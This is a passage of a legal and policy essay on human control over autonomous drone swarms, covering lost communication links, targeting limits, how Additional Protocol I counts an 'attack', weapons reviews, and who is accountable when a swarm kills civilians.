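American policy doesn't clearly require a drone to stop when it loses contact with its operator. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a 2012 directive under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should seek further input or terminate the engagement. A drone that loses its link and continues searching might still be doing what its operator intended.

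Somebody also has to decide how long a drone can go without a message before its permission expires. If one missed message were enough, brief interference would stop the drone. If the limit were 30 seconds, the drone could lose contact and still complete the whole 20-second dive from the invented case. With a system like Swarmer, whose operator transmits once a minute, the limit would have to be more than a minute, or permission would expire between messages.

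Tests of software without a link don't show which kind of permission is better. Tom's Hardware describes a test, reported by the Swedish company Scaleout in June 2026, in which the organisers degraded and then cut one computer's connection. The software kept detecting objects at full speed, stored the results and sent them in order of priority when the connection returned. The test used ground stations, not armed drones. It supports the claim that software can keep recognising objects without a link, but a commander would still have to decide whether to let a drone attack based on that recognition.

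### Can limits replace a live link?

Defenders of swarm-level control can argue that the operator doesn't need a live link if she has set tight limits on area, time and the number of attacks. The limits are stored on the drones, so they can still apply when her orders no longer get through. Defenders can also compare the swarm to an artillery shell, which nobody can recall after firing.

Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, partly support this argument. They want users to be able to predict an attack's effects by limiting its area, duration and types of target. But they say older air-defence guns raised fewer concerns both because the guns stay in one place and fire at simple targets such as incoming missiles, and because the user is nearby, can notice changes, and can adapt the weapon or switch it off. The user of a jammed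 swarm can't notice changes, adapt the swarm or switch it off, even if its limits are strict.

The comparison with a shell works best if the drones are out of contact for only a short time. Suppose civilians arrive in the box at random, on average once every two hours in open country and once every ten minutes in a suburb. The chance that somebody arrives after contact ends is:

| Time without contact | Open country | Suburb |
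|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 39% |
| 40 minutes | 28% | 98% |

The drones look for armoured vehicles, so they would not attack most of these people. But the operator would want to know about their arrival before a strike. A time limit can serve much of the purpose of a live link when it is five minutes in open country, but not when it is forty minutes in a suburb.

A limit on area works only if the drones calculate their position correctly. If false satellite signals shift their calculated position by 500 metres, the area they keep to shifts too, and it may include a village that the operator had excluded. A time limit is more reliable because each drone can carry its own clock.

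A limit on the number of attacks can fail when the network splits. Suppose the swarm may attack four times, and the drones split into two groups of six. If each group counts only its own attacks, the total could reach eight. The designer could prevent this by giving four of the drones permission for one attack each before launch. But if the enemy shot one of them down, the swarm couldn't safely pass its permission to another drone, because the missing drone might only be out of contact.

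None of these limits changes when circumstances do. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire ten minutes into a mission, drones that can't receive orders may keep attacking for another thirty minutes. Their operator also can't carry out her legal duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. McAuliffe writes that Russian officials describe human control as the ability to alter a weapon, deactivate it or limit such things as its targets. Once a V2U without a link is in the air, its operator can't alter or deactivate it and has to rely on the limits already set.

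Tight limits can therefore replace a live link for short attacks in places where little is likely to change. For longer missions, the operator could set limits that tighten when a drone loses contact. Its permission might last forty minutes and cover the whole box while the link works, but shrink to two minutes and only the open fields in the north once the link is lost. If jamming began in the twentieth minute, the permission would run out in the twenty-second, three minutes before the tractors arrived.

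## Does the law of war require a human decision for each target?

The law of war probably doesn't require a person to approve each target at the moment of attack, but it does require the people behind an attack to have good grounds to believe that whatever their weapon strikes will be a lawful target and that the strikes won't cause excessive civilian harm. In an empty desert, the hypothetical operator can meet this requirement for all twelve strikes before she launches. In a town she usually can't, so unless somebody keeps making judgements during the mission, she can't lawfully launch the swarm.

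Some lawyers would not accept that answer. SIPRI (2023), a report from a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats it as undisputed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but finds the law's interpretation partly unclear or disputed. For swarms, much of the dispute is about the meaning of "attack".

### Four articles

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which took effect in December 1978. Four of its articles matter here:

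- Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".
- Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those that aren't directed at a specific military objective. It also forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective.
- Article 57 contains the duty of precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.
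- Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

The ICRC counted 169 states that had agreed to the protocol by April 2010. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France are parties. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not.

Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, applies many of the same rules to states outside the treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites customary rules alongside the treaty's rules on distinction, indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions. The United States accepts the core of these rules but has criticised how the ICRC compiled its list of customary law. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons is customary, though the United States reviews its own weapons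 as a matter of policy.

### One attack or many?

In *Combat Drones: Hives, Swarms, and Autonomous Action?* (2018), Francis Grimal and Jae Sundaram examined whether swarms can comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The answer depends partly on what counts as one attack, because most of these duties apply to an "attack" and Article 49 doesn't specify how much violence makes up one. If the forty-minute mission is a single attack, one human assessment may cover it, but if each engagement is a separate attack, somebody has to assess each of up to twelve engagements.

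Whether autonomous weapons are legal at all can depend on what counts as an attack. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, points out that counting each shot as an attack rules them out entirely, while counting each activation permits extensive autonomous activity. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) presents his example, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon twice in one day. At noon it fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes.

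The commander has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts as an attack, eight if each tank does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's own method, which groups strikes that are close together in time and space, gives five. Presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, while the four tanks in the city were far enough apart to count separately.

### The case for one attack

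If a commander fires forty rockets at an ammunition depot, almost everyone would call it one attack, and nobody expects her to make forty decisions. Supporters of swarms can argue that sending a swarm against one enemy tank force is also one attack, and doesn't require a separate decision for each tank.

Some authority supports them. An ICRC commentary, cited in court materials collected by the Case Matrix Network, describes an attack as "a specific military operation limited in time and place". The hypothetical operator's mission fits this description well, since it is limited to a box on a map and to forty minutes. Some states also insist on measuring military advantage for an attack as a whole, as Britain did when it ratified the protocol. This makes sense if the aim is to stop an armoured advance, because destroying twelve tanks might achieve that and destroying one probably wouldn't.

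The same court materials include a broader definition from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which called an attack a "course of conduct" involving acts of violence. This definition gives less support than it seems to for treating a swarm's strikes as one attack, because the judgments behind it concerned crimes against humanity, where an "attack" on a civilian population can last for months. Applying it to proportionality would let a commander make a single assessment for an entire campaign, which no one would want.

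A better argument is that commanders rarely choose targets in one step. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari 2026) describes target selection as gradually narrowing a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. By the time the operator launches, she has excluded everything outside the box and everything that isn't an armoured vehicle. But the last step is choosing a particular vehicle from those that remain, and that is also the last chance to exclude an ambulance.

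### The case for many

Roff and Moyes base their demand for human judgement over each attack on Article 57, whose wording they take to show what the treaty's drafters wanted. But they also say that telling armed forces to obey the law isn't enough, because the meaning of "attack" can shift with technology, and that a requirement of meaningful human control should keep that meaning fixed. This is a good reason to adopt such a requirement, but in giving it they come close to conceding that existing law doesn't clearly contain one.

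*Targeting People* (2019), a briefing from Moyes's organisation Article 36, discusses planners who "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force. In a town, who is nearby depends on when and where force is used.

The best textual support for this view is the treaty's ban on treating separate objectives in a town as one. If five tanks stand in different neighbourhoods, a commander may not bomb the whole town as a single target. Defenders of swarms can answer that their drones hit each tank separately and leave the streets in between alone, so the swarm avoids the destruction the rule was written to prevent. The strikes are indeed separate, but a commander who makes one proportionality assessment for the whole town is still treating the five tanks as one objective when she weighs the harm.

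A hypothetical example illustrates the danger. Suppose a commander believes that destroying one tank could justify at most three civilian deaths, though the law sets no such exchange rate. Twelve tanks are spread around a town. Eleven have nobody near them, and the twelfth is next to a bus with twenty passengers.

If the whole mission counts as one attack, she compares the 20 expected deaths with a limit of 36, and the attack is within it. If each engagement counts as a separate attack, she compares the 20 deaths with a limit of 3 for the twelfth tank, and that attack exceeds it.

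Even under the one-attack reading, Article 57 requires her to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. If she can see the bus and call off the strike on the twelfth tank, she has to do so. But if she expects a bus to be near one of the tanks and doesn't know which, she can't remove that strike from the mission, and averaging over all the strikes can make the whole mission look acceptable.

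Whether a mission counts as one attack or several matters less for the duty to verify. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural, so the duty covers every objective in an attack. If a mission against twelve tanks counts as a single attack, the attacker must still verify all twelve.

### The duty to take care

Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 does not require human judgement about each target. In their reading, it requires an analysis but not that a person carry it out, and machines may one day do it as well as people or better. They also point out that states meeting under the CCW have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. On this view, the law regulates what attackers may hit and how much care they must take, and a swarm that reliably hits only tanks can comply without anyone approving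 each tank.

This argument is right that individual approvals aren't required, but wrong to suggest that a machine could take over the legal judgement. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes distinction as a demand on combatants, and Article 57 is also addressed to people. The ICRC therefore concludes that people can use machines for technical tasks but must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful. That conclusion doesn't require them to repeat the judgement for every vehicle.

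The legality of an attack also depends on the care the attacker took, not only on the result. An attacker may have obeyed the law if she did everything feasible to check her target but still hit a bus. Firing blindly into a town is unlawful even if the shots happen to hit only tanks. A commander who had no idea what a swarm might strike therefore can't use its good record as an excuse.

### Many attacks, one moment of assessment

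The ICRC combines parts of both readings. It counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon strikes the target several times at once. But it holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The operator's mission could therefore consist of twelve attacks that all begin at launch.

The ICRC reasons that only people can make the legal assessment, and that they must make it before they activate the weapon because, by definition, nobody intervenes afterward. Here the ICRC takes the weapon's design as given. A critic could reply that if each attack needs a human assessment, armies should build weapons that leave time for a person to make one after activation.

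On the ICRC's reading, commanders must still ensure before launch that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the mission. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. For example, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to send a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, or to activate the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

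This means the hypothetical operator can't launch if her software might mistake a tracked excavator for a tank and she knows that people are using excavators in the box. She also can't launch if she hasn't found out what else the software might confuse with a tank.

The ICRC would rule out some swarms wherever they were launched. It argues that commanders can know the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities, so swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That seems too sweeping. In a desert that contains only enemy tanks, emergent behaviour may change which tank is hit first, but every tank is still a military objective. The argument is much stronger for a swarm intended for use in towns, because whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature depends on its normal or expected circumstances of use.

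### The desert and the town

In the first version of the example, the box covers six square kilometres of desert where reconnaissance has found enemy tanks and nobody else. In the second, the box includes a town, and after twenty minutes a bus drives in and stops next to a tank.

| Reading | Desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mission is one attack | One assessment at launch is enough | One assessment at launch, which has to include foreseeable traffic |
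| Each engagement is an attack and needs its own human decision | Somebody has to assess every tank | Somebody has to assess every tank, and can refuse the one next to the bus |
| Each engagement is an attack, but all of them begin at launch (ICRC) | One assessment at launch, covering every possible strike | The launch is probably unlawful, because buses are foreseeable in a town |
| Strikes close together in time and space form one attack (Kwik) | One assessment for each cluster of tanks | One assessment for each cluster, so a strike after the bus arrives may need a new one |

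In the desert, a separate decision for each tank adds little protection. It might save a crew that has climbed out to surrender, or an armoured ambulance that reconnaissance missed, but a careful commander could reasonably judge these risks low enough to launch without approving each target individually.

If the forty-minute mission in the town is one attack, the operator's duty to cancel or suspend it lasts all forty minutes, which supporters of the one-attack reading may not want. Her legal responsibilities don't end at launch. If she sees the bus in the twentieth minute and can't stop only the strike next to it, she may have to suspend the entire mission.

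Article 57 requires attackers to stop when a problem "becomes apparent", but doesn't specify to whom. On a narrow reading, it must be apparent to the commander herself, so she could avoid the duty to stop by switching off her screen. The duty to take constant care should prevent this by requiring her to keep watching when feasible.

It is less clear whether a commander must always be able to cancel an attack, which is a separate question from whether the drones would receive the order. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020) found that the main participants in the debate disagreed. Requiring every attack to remain stoppable until impact would outlaw ordinary artillery shells, and almost nobody wants that. It makes more sense to say that the ability to cancel should matter more the longer an attack lasts and the more likely circumstances are to change.

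### Tests in between

Kwik thinks both extreme ways of counting are inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting. He would use how close strikes are in time and space to decide how often a commander has to verify targets or cancel attacks, and which strikes she may weigh together for proportionality. If the operator's swarm destroyed a column of four tanks in the first minute and eight scattered vehicles over the next thirty-nine, his method might count nine attacks.

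Counting each cluster of strikes as a separate attack is close to how soldiers think about an attack. It also avoids averaging the expected harm to civilians on a bus in one neighbourhood with that from strikes on empty yards in another. But this approach is hard to use with a swarm that chooses its own targets, because the operator doesn't know at launch how the strikes will cluster. She can't tell how many attacks she is launching until they are over.

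Fixed time limits would be easier to apply, though the law doesn't contain any. An army could decide that each assessment is valid for five minutes, so a forty-minute mission would need one at launch and seven renewals. If the bus arrived just before the twenty-minute renewal, the operator could withhold permission for the next five minutes. If it arrived a minute later, the drones could attack during the four minutes that might pass before she checked again. Shorter periods would reduce this danger but bring her closer to approving each target.

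An operator could use limits on area to separate places where one assessment is enough from places where it isn't. If fields cover the northern half of the box and houses the southern half, the operator could let the swarm attack in the north without further approval but require it to ask before attacking in the south.

The type of target also affects how long a judgement stays valid. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become military only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is being used that way. If the operator authorizes attacks on lorries, her judgement could be out of date within minutes, while a tank usually remains a lawful target for hours. But she can't tell from the type of target whether a civilian bus is parked beside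 it.

A test based on changed circumstances deals with the bus directly. The operator's permission would last as long as the facts behind it stayed the same. Before launch, she might write down that there were no civilians or friendly vehicles in the box and that the enemy was still fighting. If any of these stopped being true, the drones would need new permission. This fits Article 57 better than a fixed time limit, because the duty to cancel also depends on what changes. But it works only if somebody is watching for the changes, so a time limit would still be a useful backup.

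### Shells, mines and loitering munitions

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, says that the law binds a commander who uses a swarm just as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. That is correct, but meeting the same duties can require different work with each weapon. In an artillery barrage, one order may send hundreds of shells towards a position the commander has identified. Nobody decides where each shell lands, but it's possible to assess the position before firing.

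The hypothetical operator has identified a box of six square kilometres, but her objectives are the vehicles inside it, which she hasn't located. An area of land can itself be a military objective, for example if enemy troops need to cross it, but most of her box has no such value. The comparison with artillery works well if she has found twelve tanks and wants the swarm to destroy them, but not if she wants the swarm to find them.

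A minefield is a closer match in this respect, because the person who lays a mine doesn't know who will set it off. The law also places the human assessment at the time the mine is laid. The ICRC notes that the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies to minelaying several rules that usually apply to attacks. This supports the ICRC's view that an autonomous attack begins at activation.

But the protocol requires commanders to consider a minefield's effects on civilians for as long as it exists, and they may not treat separate objectives in a town as one. Mines also stay where they are, so an army can fence them off and put up warning signs. A swarm moves around looking for targets, and a fence around six square kilometres of town would do little to protect the people inside. On the other hand, the operator's mission ends after forty minutes, while a mine can kill somebody decades later.

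The law has accepted mines, which kill without a human decision for each victim, but their history should worry anyone who cites them in defense of swarms. Armies used mines so carelessly that states adopted special rules to restrict them, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

The closest comparison is with a loitering munition that searches for its own target, as some existing ones do. An army might send one to find enemy radars and crash into the first it detects. Since the munition strikes only once, there is only one attack, whether attacks are counted by activation, shot or target.

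This comparison fails when one launch sends out twelve drones. An operator who launches twelve munitions separately makes twelve decisions, and she can stop after the third if the first two have hit tractors. A single order to a swarm removes those chances to stop unless she sends the drones in waves.

The drones in a swarm also affect one another's targets. In the earlier example of two drones and two vehicles, the loss of one drone led the other to switch from a vehicle in an open field to one beside a farmhouse. Article 57 also says that if attackers can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. If the two vehicles were equally important, the drone should have stayed on course for the one in the field. A loitering munition sent after one known vehicle doesn't create this problem, because it has no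 second vehicle to switch to.

### What a weapons review can settle

The operator couldn't have corrected that choice in time, but a weapons review under Article 36 could have found the problem years earlier. A reviewer could ask how the allocation rule chooses between two equally valuable targets, and require the designer to make the rule give weight to nearby houses.

Oktenli wants reviewers to examine the composition rule in the same way and to establish, before the swarm flies, where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. The earlier voting example supports this, because two rules that worked identically at full strength posed very different risks to civilian vehicles once the swarm had lost two drones. Reviewers who looked only at the cameras and warheads would reach the same result for both swarms.

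Article 36 requires states to consider whether a weapon's use would be illegal in "some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a swarm with conditions. She could approve it for deserts and open sea, limit it to a few minutes where civilians might arrive, and require approval of each target in towns. But she can't know whether a bus route runs through the swarm's assigned area on a given day, so the commander who launches it still has to find that out.

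## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a swarm?

The state that launched the swarm is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because nobody has to prove that any one person meant to do wrong. A commander could be guilty of a war crime if she knew her swarm would hit civilians, and perhaps if she knowingly took a serious risk that it would. The operator, the developer and the official who approved the weapon are mostly harder to convict, partly because each can often say they relied on somebody else.

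Suppose a commander sends the twelve drones over the town without checking the bus routes. In the twentieth minute, a bus drives into the box. The software misclassifies it as a troop carrier, and a drone destroys the bus, killing its twenty passengers. The commander chose the box, the time limit and the target profile, but this time a different person, the operator, watched the screen.

The deaths alone don't prove that anyone broke the law. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, note that international humanitarian law forbids launching an attack against civilians, but not all harm to them. The lawyers would first argue about whether anyone launched an attack against the bus.

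### The state

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Its soldiers' conduct is attributable to it. A responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation. No individual has to be at fault unless the rule the state broke requires fault.

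This exception could matter for the bus. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians "shall not be the object of attack", which some lawyers take to cover only deliberate attacks. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes the resulting dispute. The United States argues that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons even when a malfunction causes them. If the United States is right and the strike was a pure accident, the passengers' families may have to hope for a voluntary payment.

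The state may have broken other rules before the swarm took off, for instance by failing to review the weapon properly or to train its soldiers. But Bo and colleagues point out that other states rarely pursue such failures unless they lead to a more serious violation, because a skipped review doesn't by itself injure anyone. States also don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn what the reviewers missed.

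### What the commander had in mind

A criminal court must establish what the accused intended or knew, as well as a breach of the law. The two main treaties define the required mental state differently. Additional Protocol I requires that the accused acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". Under that test, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

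The main dispute is about recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. The ICRC and international tribunals hold that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes it.

| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to hit the bus | War crime | War crime |
| She was practically certain the swarm would hit a bus | War crime | War crime |
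| She foresaw a serious risk and took it without justification | War crime, according to the ICRC | Many scholars say no |
| She didn't foresee the risk but should have | No war crime | No war crime |
| She couldn't have foreseen it | No war crime | No war crime |

The same decision could therefore make the commander guilty under one treaty but not the other. Some countries' national laws also punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

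### An error rate, a warning and a hidden flaw

Suppose the commander had read a test report showing that 2% of engagements hit the wrong target. If the errors are independent, each mission has a 21.5% chance of at least one wrong attack, as in the earlier example. She knew of a risk, but she wasn't practically certain of the result, so a conviction under the Rome Statute is unlikely. Under Additional Protocol I, much depends on where she sent the swarm. The risk might be justifiable in a desert, where the wrong target is probably a wreck, and unjustifiable on a street with buses.

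Over fifty such missions, the chance of at least one wrong attack exceeds 99.999%, so a commander who orders all fifty can be practically certain that the swarm will hit something it shouldn't. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the chance for each mission is still about one in five. Judging each attack separately seems right for criminal guilt. Any general in a long war can be practically certain that her artillery will kill some civilians by mistake, and few people would call her a war criminal for knowing this. An army can therefore be sure that its swarms will kill by mistake, although none of its commanders knows enough about any one attack to be guilty.

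A high enough error rate might make the weapon itself unlawful. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and whether it should be compared with human soldiers. They doubt that anyone can answer these questions in the abstract.

A specific warning would make the case against the commander much stronger. Suppose the weapon's manual reported that the software had mistaken one in three buses for troop carriers, and therefore restricted the swarm to open country. If four buses pass through the box in forty minutes, and the errors are independent, the chance that the drones attack at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. That is strong evidence of recklessness, though a defence lawyer could still argue that 80% falls short of practical certainty. However, experts whom Bo and colleagues cite suggest that using a weapon outside the limits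 set by its legal review can help to prove intent or knowledge.

The operator might also report the bus during the mission, and the commander might let the attack continue although she could stop it. Boulanin and Bo ask whether failing to suspend such an attack would count as a deliberate attack on civilians, and treat the question as open. Additional Protocol I requires states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule about omissions because its negotiators couldn't agree on one. A commander who would clearly be guilty if she had sent a drone at the bus might therefore not be guilty if she watched one fly there and did nothing.

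Finally, suppose the software fails only when a low sun shines on a wet white roof, and nobody had any reason to suspect this. The commander has committed no crime, because she couldn't have foreseen the strike. If ordinary testing would have revealed the flaw, somebody was probably negligent, but negligence isn't enough for these war crimes under either treaty. Depending on the country, the result might be a criminal charge under national law, a disciplinary penalty or nothing.

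### Why a drone isn't a subordinate

Prosecutors who can't prove that the commander intended the strike could turn to the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes a military commander criminally responsible for war crimes by her forces if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. Some scholars would even call a commander negligent if she knew of a software update that would make her weapon more accurate and didn't install it.

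But command responsibility requires somebody under her command to have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge. If the operator didn't mean to hit the bus, he probably committed no war crime, so the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. The doctrine would fit better if he had secretly added buses to the target profile and she had ignored signs of it.

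Some lawyers think a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon is similar to a commander's relationship to a soldier. That view is hard to reconcile with the principles the UN expert group adopted in 2019, under which accountability can't pass to machines and people shouldn't treat these weapons as if they were human.

Treating drones as subordinates would also create a perverse result. A commander is responsible only for forces under her effective control. Some scholars argue that she has this control over an autonomous weapon only if she can monitor it in real time, change its instructions and abort its mission. By that test, she would stop being responsible for the drones as soon as an enemy jammed them, even if she chose to send them into the jamming.

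Command responsibility therefore can't rescue the comparison with mission command, because it too depends on subordinates who can stand trial.

### The developer and the official

The engineer who trained the recognition software may have done so four years before the killing, in another country and in peacetime. A prosecutor would probably accuse him of aiding a war crime. To be guilty of that under the Rome Statute, he must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who only wanted to sell good software had no such purpose. The prosecutor would also have to connect the engineer's work to the armed conflict, which would be easier if he had sent the army an update during the war. He also can't be guilty of aiding a crime if nobody in the army committed one.

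Suing him or his company may not be much easier. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, finds significant hurdles in both criminal and civil law to holding anyone personally accountable for the actions of fully autonomous weapons.

The official who approved the swarm is hard to convict for similar reasons, but her review affects whether others can be held responsible. The commander can't plead ignorance if the official warned about buses, but can claim to have trusted the review if it didn't cover them. Bo and colleagues accept that users may assume that the people before them acted in good faith. The official could say in turn that she trusted the company's test data, the company could say that nobody told it the swarm would fly over towns, and both they and the commander might be telling the truth.

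### Four difficulties

A court would face several of these problems at once. Bo and colleagues, who work at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, give four reasons why it is hard to trace violations involving autonomous weapons back to states and people:

1. Lawyers disagree about what the law of war requires of people who develop and use these weapons.
2. The weapons' unpredictability sharpens old disputes about unintended harm and recklessness.
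3. Many people take part in developing and using the weapons, and it is unclear how their duties fit together.
4. Opaque software can make it hard to investigate a strike, though digital logs might make it easier.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, attributes the list to Vincent Boulanin, one of the three SIPRI researchers, but changes the fourth reason. His version is that the system's conduct is hard to foresee when the commander commits to using it, whereas the original concerns finding out afterwards what happened. The difference matters because investigators might use a good log to establish exactly why a drone hit the bus without establishing that anybody could have predicted it.

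Boulanin and Bo suggest that states address the third problem with a "scheme of responsibility", which would set out who has to do what, and when each person's duties begin and end. For the bus, it might require the commander to check for civilian traffic and the official to test the software on common civilian vehicles. The scheme wouldn't make either of them guilty of a war crime, but an investigator would know which of them to question about each duty.

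### Choosing the rule

Oktenli thinks the key moment is when engineers and commanders choose the composition rule, which turns several drones' readings into one decision to attack. He writes, "A commander cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required." He therefore wants weapons reviews to locate the human judgement in every mode.

He argues that different rules create different problems for investigators. If a strike succeeds or fails as a group, investigators can't tell from any single drone's conduct whether the operation was lawful. If one drone leads, they have to ask whether the person who set its parameters understood what the others would do. He considers responsibility relatively easy to trace when every drone's own threshold must be met, because the record contains explicit human confirmations. That may be true of the small Ukrainian teams he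 has in mind, but if five programs vote to attack the bus, the record contains five scores and no human confirmation.

Oktenli is right that nobody can find a human decision that never took place. But the composition rule doesn't settle everything. The commander chose the town long after the engineers chose the rule, and the passengers might be alive if she had chosen the desert. Moving the important decision to the design stage also moves it towards engineers and officials, who are the hardest people to convict. A review should therefore name the person who has to make each judgement as well as the point at which it takes place. For the swarm in the example, it might record:

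| Mode | Last human judgement about what to attack | Person responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each target | After a drone has found the vehicle | The operator, if he has enough time and information |
| The swarm attacks a class of target in a box | At launch | The commander |
| The drones keep searching without a link | At launch | The commander, who has to authorise this mode separately |

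A reviewer who couldn't fill in the last column for some mode would have a good reason not to approve it.

### What a record can't show

Investigators would then need to know what the swarm did. Oktenli wants a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It should show when the sensors agreed or disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, when each step happened, and whether the system's assessment fluctuated before settling. An investigator might learn, for instance, that three of five drones misclassified the bus as a troop carrier, and that their confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91 in four seconds.

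The record also needs to cover the people involved. It should include the software version, the commander's instructions, what the operator's screen showed, and when any order to stop left the operator's console and reached the drones. Without this, investigators could reconstruct the machine's error in detail and still not know who could have prevented it.

Boulanin and Bo go further and suggest that states could prohibit technical features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, possibly including unexplainable machine learning. They also say that current machine-learning techniques for target recognition aren't explainable, so such a ban could rule out much of the software that swarms depend on. For some investigations, it might be enough to preserve the drone's images so that investigators can run them through the same software and see whether it makes the same mistake,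 even if nobody can explain why.

The record is hard to keep, because a drone that crashes into its target may destroy its own copy. It could send the data to the operator or to other drones first, but not if the enemy is jamming it. Some data can survive the crash. Ukrainian investigators recovered code and stored images from the Russian drone that exploded at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in saying that on jammed missions it becomes impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted. But that drone came down on the Ukrainian side, so the investigators had the wreckage and the army that launched it did not.

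Even a complete record can't show that the sensor data were true. Suppose an enemy gains access to the drones' shared map and, over several weeks, moves the front line on it a few streets at a time, until the bus station appears to be an enemy vehicle park. Every drone uses the same false map, so their logs match and the probabilities look normal. Oktenli warns about such slow manipulation and wants armed forces to protect the integrity of the data as a separate duty. Investigators would need evidence that never passed through the swarm, such as satellite pictures or testimony from people who live near the station.

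### Blaming the person at the screen

The operator is the easiest person to find, because he was on duty and his name is in the log. But he may have had no chance to save the bus. In the earlier example, noticing a mistake, deciding to stop and getting the order to the drone took 15 seconds. If the drone began its attack 200 metres from the bus and flew at 20 metres per second, he had only 10 seconds.

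Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term "moral crumble zone" (usually spelled "crumple", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash) for cases where a human becomes the scapegoat for a faulty design that never gave him enough time or information to intervene. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on a motorway.

The law of war crimes gives the operator some protection, because a prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness. Negligence may be hard to prove too. Bo and colleagues note that overreliance on automation, complicated interfaces and opaque software can keep users from noticing a risk. The operator is probably in more danger from an internal inquiry, which could end his career without proof of a crime. A log that records only "operator approved, 14:20:07" would increase that danger. If it also records that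 he had five seconds and a blurred picture, investigators have reason to look at the people who designed his job.

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* argues against looking only for the "almost mythological figure" of the human in the loop, and proposes asking whether a technology increases or reduces the degree to which anyone in the organisation will answer for the harm. By that standard, adding an operator who can't intervene makes accountability worse, because he draws attention away from everyone else. But an operator who had a clear view of the bus for a minute and a working stop button should have to explain why he didn't press it.

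### Is the existing law enough?

Oktenli thinks states don't need to rewrite the law, only to apply it earlier, when they choose how a swarm makes decisions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks rules based on individual intent can't deal with unlawful killings by a swarm. He argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch matters for liability, and a commander whose swarm then kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution. He wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

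Applying the law earlier would help in more cases than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests. Conduct before launch can be strong evidence of guilt. If a review warns about buses and a commander still sends the swarm into a town, later jamming doesn't change what she decided. A thorough review also uncovers some hidden flaws, so fewer people can honestly say they didn't know about them. And the law doesn't rest entirely on individual intent, because a state can be responsible even when no soldier is guilty.

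But Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about the remaining cases. An official who carelessly approves a swarm, or an engineer who carelessly tests it, can contribute to twenty deaths without committing a war crime under either treaty. Better reviews and records would expose the carelessness but wouldn't make it a crime. Holding companies liable would give them a reason to test how their software handles buses, though secrecy about a customer's plans may keep a company from knowing where the swarm will fly.

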